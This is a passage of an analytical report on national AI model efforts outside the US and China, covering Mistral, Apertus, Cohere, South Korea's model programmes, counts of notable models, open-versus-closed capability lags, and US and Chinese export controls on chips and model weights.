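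In August 2026 Mistral announced that it would also host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai. Customers can run a Chinese model in a European data centre, and Mistral earns money from the computing, whichever model they choose. Brookings sees Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia hardware, Microsoft's financing and the sale of computing capacity as a sign of the pressure on a European company trying to compete alone.

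### Apertus and confidential translation in Switzerland

Switzerland's Apertus is a public project with no need to sell anything. The technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, which took about

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

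Apertus is more open than any of the Gulf models compared earlier. Like the later Prelude 9B, it is open about its training as well as its weights. Apertus's developers left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including pages collected before the objection. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English.

Apertus's developers disclosed what they trained it on. They could not have done this fully with an adaptation of Llama or Qwen, because Meta and Alibaba don't disclose their training data. The disclosure helps a public office that has to defend its choice of model in court or check the model for copyrighted or personal material.

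The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton can keep the documents on its own machines, as it could with any downloaded model. If Llama Scout did not get the same fine-tuning, the comparison mostly shows the benefit of fine-tuning on good examples. Apertus remains well behind frontier models, but that matters less for a narrow task like this one.

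### Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells models to companies and governments that want to keep their data on their own systems. A bank can install a Cohere model in its own data centre and connect it to internal files. Cohere designs its models for this kind of use. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters but can run on two GPUs. In 2024, Canada's government agreed to contribute up to C$240 million towards computing for Cohere.

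Cohere trained its models itself, so it can license the weights on its own terms and tell cautious customers where they came from. If it sold a fine-tuned Llama, Meta's licence would still apply, and competitors could start from the same weights.

In 2026 Cohere took over Germany's Aleph Alpha, which gave it an initial base of European customers looking for an alternative to American suppliers. Aleph Alpha had once trained its own large models, but in 2024 it switched to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, because it no longer believed that a European language model was enough to support a business.

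### Does the Korean steel precedent apply?

The infant-industry argument is that a country can be right to support an industry in which foreign rivals are better and cheaper, because the industry will improve with practice. *Against Comparative Advantage* applies this to AI, using the example of Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel. The country had almost no iron ore reserves, steelmaking needed a lot of capital and skilled labour, and neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan for the planned mill, POSCO. South Korea built it anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world.

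The essay's author, who once worked on the British government team that decided against a "BritGPT", argues that middle powers should still try first to get access to American frontier models, with a state-backed laboratory as a fallback. Washington could restrict that access, American open models lag behind the closed ones, and Chinese models may be unsafe for sensitive uses or stop being free. A laboratory could also give a government more leverage when it negotiates for access.

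An infant industry is a good investment only if its later gains repay the early costs with interest. At 5% interest, Seoul's $3.5 billion would have to bring in about $280 million a year if the benefits lasted 20 years, but $1.9 billion a year if they lasted only two. Unlike a steel mill, which runs for decades, a model can fall behind within a year, so most of the lasting value would have to come from the engineers, the data and the customers.

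POSCO could also win buyers by selling cheaper steel. A Korean developer cannot undercut a free Chinese model, which is why Brookings thinks near-frontier Chinese weights weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. The developer can still compete on running costs, as Upstage does with its tokenizer, or sell installation and support. But Mistral's decision to host GLM-5.2 and Aleph Alpha's retreat suggest that even companies able to train their own models find it hard to earn enough from them. POSCO also started with Japanese money and engineering help, so its history supports learning from foreign technology as much as starting from nothing.

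The objection is weaker where price is not the main concern. An army may refuse to use Chinese weights in case someone has hidden harmful behaviour in them, and SK Telecom has already supplied the earlier A.X K1 for defence applications. Free weights also come with conditions. According to Kan and colleagues, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3.

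For such uses, a government funds a domestic model as insurance, and Motif showed that this can be cheap. Spending $30 million a year on one such model would take less than 1% of the money set aside for Seoul's frontier project. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models tomorrow, Korean firms would need a domestic replacement only once their copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro became outdated. They would then depend on engineers who could train something better. South Korea has therefore taken a risk by ending its support for Motif, which Kan and colleagues think may have to move abroad to find money and computing.

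## How many countries build models, and how far behind they are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* described model development as "increasingly global, with notable launches from the Middle East, Latin America, and Southeast Asia". Falcon, Sabiá and SEA-LION are examples. But launches in new countries do not necessarily make model development less concentrated, because American and Chinese developers have been launching more models too.

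### Notable models by country

The AI Index counts each year's "notable" models by country. It assigns a model to every country where one of the authors' institutions is based, so an international project can count more than once.

| Country or territory | Models from 2024 | Models from 2025, first count | Models from 2025, revised count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 15 | 30 | 35 |
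| South Korea | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| France | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | – | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | – | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | – | – | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | – | – |

The 2024 figures come from the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index report. The first count for 2025 comes from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, and the revised count comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). A dash means the chart does not show that place. The charts cover only some places, but they include several countries with a single model, so they are unlikely to leave out a country with more.

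On this measure, model development was almost as concentrated in the United States and China in 2025 as in 2024. The two countries had 55 of the 62 entries for 2024, or 89%, and 94 of the 107 in the revised count for 2025, or 88%. Entries from everywhere else rose from seven to 13, because South Korea gained seven while the others together lost one. The 2025 charts include no models from the Middle East or Latin America, and only one from Southeast Asia, which came from Singapore.

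### How Epoch AI chooses notable models

Stanford HAI takes its counts from a database that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art results, usually on a recognised benchmark
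- historical significance equivalent to the conditions above
- a decision by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as these

The conditions favour large companies. If the most expensive model cost $300 million to train, the 1% rule sets the threshold at $3 million. By the estimates in earlier sections, Latam-GPT's training run cost about $200,000 and SEA-LION v4.8's about $26,000. A model can therefore miss the list even if it is the best in the world at a language such as Burmese.

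Epoch AI's staff can also only include models they hear about, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that they may overlook releases from countries that get less coverage. Falcon H1 34B, an Emirati model, seems to be an example. No Emirati model appears in the charts for 2025, but training Falcon H1 34B would have cost about $6 million at the speed and price assumed for K2-Horizon, and that may well be enough to qualify.

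After Stanford HAI published the 2026 edition on 13 April, South Korea's science ministry asked it to check again for Korean models. Ten days later, the ministry announced that the country's count would rise from five to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The American and Chinese counts rose in the same revision because Stanford HAI replaced a 12 February copy of the database with one from 22 April. The often-cited counts of 50 American, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean models therefore describe the same year as the later counts of 59, 35 and 8.

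DigitalToday (2026) lists the eight Korean models. Four are from LG and five came out of the government's contest, so at least one is in both groups. The five include Naver's entry, which the ministry disqualified in January over its Chinese component. LG's four models tied it with DeepSeek in the revised count for 2025, although DeepSeek's models had far more influence on other developers. South Korea's third place is recent. It ranked tenth in Epoch AI's cumulative list up to November 2025, with 17 of 948 models, according to The Asia Business Daily.

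A government with staff to check the list of models can raise its country's count by 60% in ten days, so countries whose governments don't check are probably undercounted. Counts for recent years also rise over time. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index broke down 61 notable models from 2024 by how developers released them, and the 2026 edition had 98 for the same year.

### All recorded models, and public supercomputers

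Epoch AI also keeps a longer list, which includes models that are not notable. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) breaks it down by region and separately counts AI supercomputers that governments own or share with companies:

| Region | Models recorded by 2025 | Public or public-private AI supercomputers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,743 (United States: 1,618) | 41 |
| China | 849 | 85 |
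| Europe and Central Asia | 666 | 44 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 330 | 27 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 74 | 3 |
| South Asia | 21 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 8 |

The United States and China account for 67% of these models, compared with 88% of the notable ones. The longer list therefore better supports the claim that model development is global, but it's less clear that development is becoming more global. From 2018 to 2025, East Asia's model count, excluding China, rose from 16% to 20% of the US count, while that of Europe and Central Asia fell from 54% to 41%.

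The figure for Latin America is too low. At least five models had come out there by the end of 2025: three Sabiá models, Amazônia IA and GAIA. The list has no models from sub-Saharan Africa, although researchers have published several for African languages. Stanford HAI calls its figures conservative for regions where developers document their models less systematically.

The supercomputer column counts machines regardless of size and excludes purely private ones, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity. Europe and Central Asia went from three public machines in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely through a joint EU programme, and now have more than North America. Yet Europe produced only two of the notable models from 2025. Latin America has more public machines than the Middle East, but CENIA rented Amazon's computers for Latam-GPT, as Abu Dhabi's TII did for Falcon 180B.

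Total computing capacity would be a better guide. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The South Korean government rented roughly 3,000 chips for the first round of its contest, less than 0.02% of that total.

### Government projects in 67 countries

Many more countries have government-backed projects than have produced notable models. In August 2026, CNAS listed 184 such projects in 67 countries, about a third of the world's countries. In 2023 it had found only 16 governments with one, most of them in wealthy countries. All ten countries that joined the list in the first half of 2026 have low or middle incomes, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay.

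Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026. Of these, 80% were for infrastructure, up from 62% in the previous six months, and 5% were for data, which leaves about six projects for models. Of the countries in the index, 40% back just one project, and some of those projects are not yet running. India backs the most projects, with 11.

About 40% of the model projects trained their models from scratch, and their number has roughly doubled every year. Two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS considers all of them far behind the frontier. The scores below support that conclusion. Size alone is weak evidence for it, since Motif 3 beat Korean rivals with more than twice as many parameters.

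Most of the other model projects whose base is public adapted foreign weights. American companies supplied three fifths of the foreign bases, down slightly from nearly two thirds at the end of 2025. Llama was still the most common base, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second. Chinese models now appear in six countries, including Egypt and Kazakhstan. Egypt has used Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

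The index supports a weaker version of Stanford HAI's statement. Many more governments are funding some part of AI, but only a minority are funding a model, and most of those models were built from American, French or Chinese weights.

### What the four-month and seven-month lags measure

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, and eight points behind on the ECI. These two figures don't fit together well. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so eight points should correspond to

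8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The difference probably comes mostly from Epoch AI's lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. Under the stricter rule mentioned earlier, the lag would be about six months, so four months is close to the most favourable estimate for open models.

Comparing individual models gives a similar result. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

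In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. This average goes back to 2023 and includes closed Chinese models, so it does not contradict the four-month figure for open models in 2026.

The best open models are mostly Chinese, so both averages mainly reflect companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A Korean or Indian developer could be much further behind.

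### A short lag and a large gap

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag with the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI. It compared each open model that beat all earlier open ones with the first closed model to score at least as high. Of 324 open models, 23 qualified. DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag, at 9.8 months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest, at 2.2 months.

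In June 2026, the best open model was GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, with a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

This is possible because a lag measures the time since the leaders passed the follower's current score, regardless of how much they have improved since then. GLM-5.2's lag would still have been 3.4 months if Claude Fable 5 had scored 52 or 90.

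The nine-point gap can be measured as a lag only once an open model reaches 60. If that had taken until mid-December, the lag at that level would have been at least six months. A falling lag can therefore mean either that the followers are catching up or that the leaders have just made a jump that the lag does not yet reflect.

Whether the time lag or the score gap matters more depends on the use. A tax office that needs a model good enough to sort letters can wait 3.4 months and then run GLM-5.2 itself, but a software company that did the same would be using a model nine points behind its competitors' Claude Fable 5.

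### Korean, Emirati, French and Indian models

South Korea's Motif 3, published in July 2026, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index that Edaily reported in August. GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March, had a score of at least 51, so the frontier had passed 47 by that date at the latest. If Motif 3 came out on 1 July, its lag was at least

1 July − 5 March = 118 days ≈ 3.9 months

or a month longer if it came out on 31 July. This is a minimum, because GPT-5.4 scored several points more than Motif 3 and an earlier model may have reached 47 first. The same method gives minimum lags for an Emirati and a French model:

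| Country | Model and release | Score | Earlier model with a higher score | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Motif 3, July 2026 | 47 (Artificial Analysis) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.9 months |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon 375B, September 2026 | 47 (Artificial Analysis) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.9 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | 134.9 (ECI) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3.5 months |

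The table does not show that France is ahead of South Korea, because Mistral Medium 3 is much older than the other two models and its true lag was probably longer than the minimum. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and coding. Measured from o1, the lag would be about five months. Mistral has released much larger models since Medium 3, including Large 4 in October 2026.

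Mistral Medium 3 also had a fairly short lag but a large gap in score. OpenAI's o3, released the month before, scored 146.8, almost 12 points more. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about ten months to gain that much.

The Emirati figure depends on Artificial Analysis having used the same version of its index in August and September. If it did, K2-Horizon matched Motif 3 about two months later.

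India's best model was further from the frontier. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that in August, Motif 3 and Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4, with 42 points, had the highest scores of any models from outside the United States and China. No Indian model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then can therefore have scored above 42. The best Claude model had 63, so the best Indian model tested was at least 21 points behind. Calculating its lag in time would require its actual score.

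Artificial Analysis put South Korea in "solid third place". The ranking is fair, since four Korean companies had models that scored 31 points or more, but South Korea was not close to second place. In August, South Korea's Motif 3 was 16 points behind the best Claude model, and it also scored below GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, as its *AI Trends* shows. That probably explains why Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October when an older Claude model had scored 63 in August. A Korean model's score of 47 in August therefore cannot show whether Korea had caught up by December. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index by country, which uses a statistical method similar to the ECI's.

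## 2026: Washington and Beijing restrict models and chips

Almost every developer outside the United States and China trains on American chips, and a growing number start from Chinese weights. In 2026 the US government cut off two leading American models for almost three weeks and tightened its chip controls. China's government drafted rules that would give it some control over the export of Chinese companies' best models.

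### The diffusion rule and the Gulf chip agreements

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, France and Canada, could buy chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries, including the Gulf states, Singapore, India, Brazil and Switzerland, got a quota.

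BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it processes. For Nvidia's H100 that is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A country's standard quota was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, puts the limit on these orders at 26.9 million TPP a year per customer, or 1,700 H100s. AI Singapore adapted its v3 models on 64 GPUs, so the quotas would hardly have affected a developer of that size. They mattered to countries that wanted to host large data centres or train models near the frontier.

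The rule also controlled model weights, but BIS limited this to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that California later chose, unless they were weaker than the best open model. Caixin Global (2025) reports that it covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips, and that open models were exempt because officials expected their benefits to outweigh the threats. An Emirati company with a large enough closed model might therefore have needed American permission to sell it abroad, but it could have published the same weights online without permission.

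Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, with Donald Trump now president, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS also promised a replacement.

Trump landed in Saudi Arabia the same day. During the trip, Nvidia agreed to sell HUMAIN 18,000 of its GB300 chips as a first delivery, and the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where much of the capacity would go to American companies. Reuters reported that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If all 500,000 were GB300s, at about 40,000 TPP each, one year's imports would have been about 25 times the standard quota for the whole period to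 2027.

The approvals came more slowly and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, with security and reporting conditions. That is still a lot of computing for developers who have trained fairly small models so far. A GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 35% of that speed, 35,000 of them could repeat all six K2-Horizon training runs in

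9 × 10<sup>24</sup> / (35,000 × 0.35 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 290,000 seconds

or three and a half days, and they would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 38 days. The Gulf states did much better out of these agreements than they would have under the diffusion rule, but they had no entitlement to the chips. Washington decided on each large sale and could attach whatever conditions it liked.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

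Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS filed an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the White House evidently took a direct interest.

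Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese companies. That is about 760 H100s. Companies from other countries under a US arms embargo count too, as do foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that work as one share a single limit, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across them. The rule also covers a data centre that switches to Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

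The limit restricts training large new models much more than adapting existing ones. At the speed assumed for K2-Horizon, 760 H100s would need about six days for a trillion tokens of extra training like humain-m3's, but almost five months to train DeepSeek-V3. A government can still hire a Chinese company to adapt a model on local chips, but a Chinese developer will struggle to train a large new one abroad without a licence.

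The same rule requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end user is, because BIS sees a risk that they will be re-exported to China. It also restores older licence requirements for many other countries, including the Gulf states. American companies in the five newly listed countries are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. Amazon, for example, can expand in Singapore or São Paulo without the licence that Indonesia's Indosat or a Brazilian university has to apply for.

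Renting from an American cloud provider is now the easiest way for most developers in these countries to get good chips. AI Singapore could manage with rented chips. Brazil may find that harder, because its national AI plan includes a supercomputer that it would probably need American permission to build.

Singapore's government said it was studying the details. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out the region's data centre boom". The government said in a statement quoted by Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expect the rule to damage the region's reputation and dampen its AI ambitions, but they also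 see a chance to tighten local oversight. The extent of the damage depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants. The rule was barely two weeks old in early December, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its category for model weights. BIS had not enforced that category since May 2025. This made little practical difference, because the US government had restricted two models without it five months before the repeal.

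### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access to only about 50 organisations. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the White House then blocked a plan to extend access to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had not announced any participant from outside the United States.

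Financial regulators worried that attackers would soon have similar tools while the banks they supervised had no way to test their defences. Germany's Bundesbank publicly asked for European access. The European Central Bank called in the risk officers of eurozone banks, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national cybersecurity agency. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, worried instead that uncontrolled access to such models would put the whole financial system at risk. ORF Middle East also quotes Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore, who admitted in parliament on 5 May that the country had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always get early access to frontier models.

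In June, the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for cybersecurity specialists. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the administration was concerned about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

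Foreign users lost Fable 5 for 19 days. The order named only two models, so they could switch to an older Claude model or another company's. Switching was a nuisance for someone drafting emails, but a company that had built Fable 5 into its claims processing or software development had to test everything again with the replacement, without warning. Mythos 5 was a bigger loss because, according to The Straits Times, only some "trusted" American organisations could use it a week after the order ended. The foreign banks and agencies that most wanted such a model still had no access.

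OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary system, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. Foreign customers of American laboratories therefore risk delays or interruptions that neither they nor the laboratories can control.

The suspension did not immediately push allies away from Washington. The European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, in late June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable or about to return. South Korea reacted more strongly to Mythos, and its officials cited it as a reason for their separate $3.5 billion frontier project. Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against China's interests, according to two of Reuters' sources for the report in The Straits Times.

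### China's draft export controls

China had already begun to hold on to its AI companies and technology. In April its state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. The commerce ministry then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, both open and closed. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a July report that the talks covered foreign downloads of model weights. Overseas customers could still have used the models as a service.

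The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The catalogue has two parts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the current version, explains that one part lists technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances. Exporters need a licence for those in the other, much longer part. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the new technologies and require licences for the other 26.

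A ministry spokesperson explained the draft in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The table combines this explanation with details from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

| Proposed treatment | What it covers in AI |
|---|---|
| Ban | Software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code; large models trained on China's "core data"; agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
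| Licence | AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities; models trained on "important data"; the largest and most capable models; agents above a set performance level; designs for stacked AI chips; fast links for large computing clusters |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad; chip manufacturing abroad; joint research with foreign resources; work on international standards |
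| No control | Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers; access to a model through an API, app or website; lightweight versions that run on a user's device |

Chinese law distinguishes "important data" from the more sensitive "core data". The ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous tools away from attackers who could use them against critical infrastructure. It promised that companies could export anything that qualifies for an automatic licence almost as soon as they reported it.

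Under the draft, restricted technology counts as exported when it moves from China to another country. When someone in Jakarta sends a request to a model on a server in Hangzhou, the weights stay in China, so nothing is exported. If a Chinese company installs a restricted model in an Indonesian ministry's data centre, the weights leave China and the company needs a licence. The company could publish the same weights worldwide under an automatic licence, but would face a proper review to give them to one foreign customer. The draft therefore restricts closed models, such as Alibaba's largest Qwen models, more than open ones.

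Stan gives the thresholds for large models, which come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. They are more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the second. The smaller models that most foreign developers adapt are nowhere near the first two. Qwen3-32B, for example, took

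6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

or 7% of the compute threshold. The top-ten threshold leaves more to the ministry, since a model's place depends on which tests one counts, and a small model could still need a licence if its developer trained it on important data.

The draft also did not cover a large part of foreign demand for Chinese AI, which comes from people who use the models through online services and never handle the weights. In April 2026, Chinese models handled over 45% of the weekly text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, according to ORF Middle East.

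### What happened after the draft

The ministries began collecting information before the rules were final. Exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, the CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately commented, and the account has a strong incentive to reassure foreign customers. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights is better evidence that open releases can continue. Moonshot published them in early November, more than two weeks after registration began, although the model is over the size threshold.

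Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final version by early December. Two earlier revisions suggest how long this could take. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes one, which added controls on battery technology. The ministries published that draft on 2 January 2025 and made it final in July. A draft from late 2022 took about a year to become final. If the AI controls take as long as these did, they will become final between about May and October 2027.

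The ministries may also soften them. After the 2022 draft, they narrowed or clarified several entries on new technologies in response to industry comments, according to the law firm Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024). The final catalogue of December 2023 had 134 entries, down from 164. Chinese AI companies want foreign customers, so they will presumably ask for similar changes.

But even an automatic licence gives the government a new step between finishing a model and publishing it. Officials could start to delay or refuse licences without a new law. In May, legal experts at a Chinese roundtable had discussed a system that would keep the most sensitive frontier models from public release. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not shutting off its open models but is making clear that it can. That fits the evidence well, since companies have good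 commercial reasons to publish weights and the state is letting them so far.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both governments also invite others to join international groups. The US-led group, Pax Silica, aims to make supplies of minerals, chips, computing, infrastructure and models more secure. According to Brookings, it had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined after initial opposition from France. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members.

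The ministry said that, under the draft export controls, it would make technology exports easier when members of the Chinese group work together on training, shared technology and common rules. It gave no details, so this may mean quicker licences or very little. But it gives countries that rely on Chinese models a reason to join the group.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed another American document, the AI Opportunity Statement, in June. The draft calls Pax Silica a commitment and says members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter, and the department declined to comment, so the draft is evidence of what some officials wanted, not of American policy.

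Kazakhstan would have the most immediate problem, because it had Chinese help with its national language model and will probably need American chips for any larger successor. Brookings points out that the wording could even cover a group that Europe, Japan and South Korea set up without China.

### What downloaded weights protect against

Suppose an Indonesian bank has downloaded Qwen3-32B and runs it on a server with eight H100s in its own building. If Washington ordered another suspension like the one in June 2026, the bank could still use the model. China's new controls would not stop it either, because they exclude technology that is already public and nobody in Beijing can access the bank's copy. The remote-access rule does not cover the bank's existing use of its chips, since the bank is not a Chinese company. The bank can keep using the model to read letters or check contracts for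 as long as the hardware works.

Several other things could still go wrong for it:

| What the bank may need | Who could withhold it | What the downloaded copy is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of Qwen | Alibaba or the Chinese government | The old model still works but falls further behind |
| New or replacement chips | The US government, through licences | The copy is useless without a machine to run it |
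| Rented computing | The cloud company or its government | The bank can move the file to another host if one has room |
| Security fixes and help with adaptation | The developer or its government | The bank's own staff have to do the work |

The later versions matter less to the bank than to a software company whose competitors use newer models. At the frontier's recent pace, an unchanged model falls another 14 points behind on the ECI each year.

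American chip controls can also affect the later versions. Chinese developers that rent computing in Southeast Asia may lose some of it under the remote-access rule, leaving them less to train the next Qwen or Kimi. Beijing's draft offers an automatic licence to a Chinese company that takes its model to its own data centre in Malaysia, but the chips for that data centre may need a licence from Washington. A foreign developer that chose Chinese weights to avoid American controls is exposed to both governments' decisions.

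Support is easy to overlook because it is usually free. Alibaba Cloud's engineers helped AI Singapore with the Qwen version of SEA-LION, and MiniMax delivered humain-m3 to HUMAIN. If the base model were on China's restricted list, officials might treat a project like MiniMax's as an export, and HUMAIN does not seem to have a team that could easily take over. AI Singapore has such a team and has already changed base models several times.

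The chip controls will probably affect the bank first, when its server wears out. An Indonesian buyer now needs an American licence for a new server with comparable chips. The bank could avoid applying for one by moving the model to an American company's data centre, which is exempt. It could still copy and change the weights, but an American company could again switch off the machine they run on, and the US government could order it to do so.

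## Whether open models give other countries more bargaining power

A good free model makes a government's threat to leave an American supplier more credible, even if the government never runs the model. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the threat's value.

### How much a supplier can demand

Economists call what a buyer would do without a deal its outside option. A sensible buyer rejects any deal that leaves it worse off than this option, so the most a supplier can demand is

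maximum demand = V − (F − s)

Here V is the value to the buyer of access to the frontier model, F is the value of the free fallback, and s is the cost of switching to the fallback. The supplier might want money, but its government could also ask for a ban on Chinese equipment or support in a diplomatic dispute.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a health ministry, and switching costs nothing. If the best open model is worth 20 to the ministry, the supplier can demand up to 80. If someone then releases an open model worth 80, the supplier can demand at most 20. The ministry is up to 60 a year better off, even if it never downloads the open model.

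The same difference measures the harm from a cut-off. In the example, the ministry would lose 80 a year if it had the poor fallback and 20 if it had the good one. Paying more would not have let foreign customers keep the two Anthropic models that Washington restricted in June 2026.

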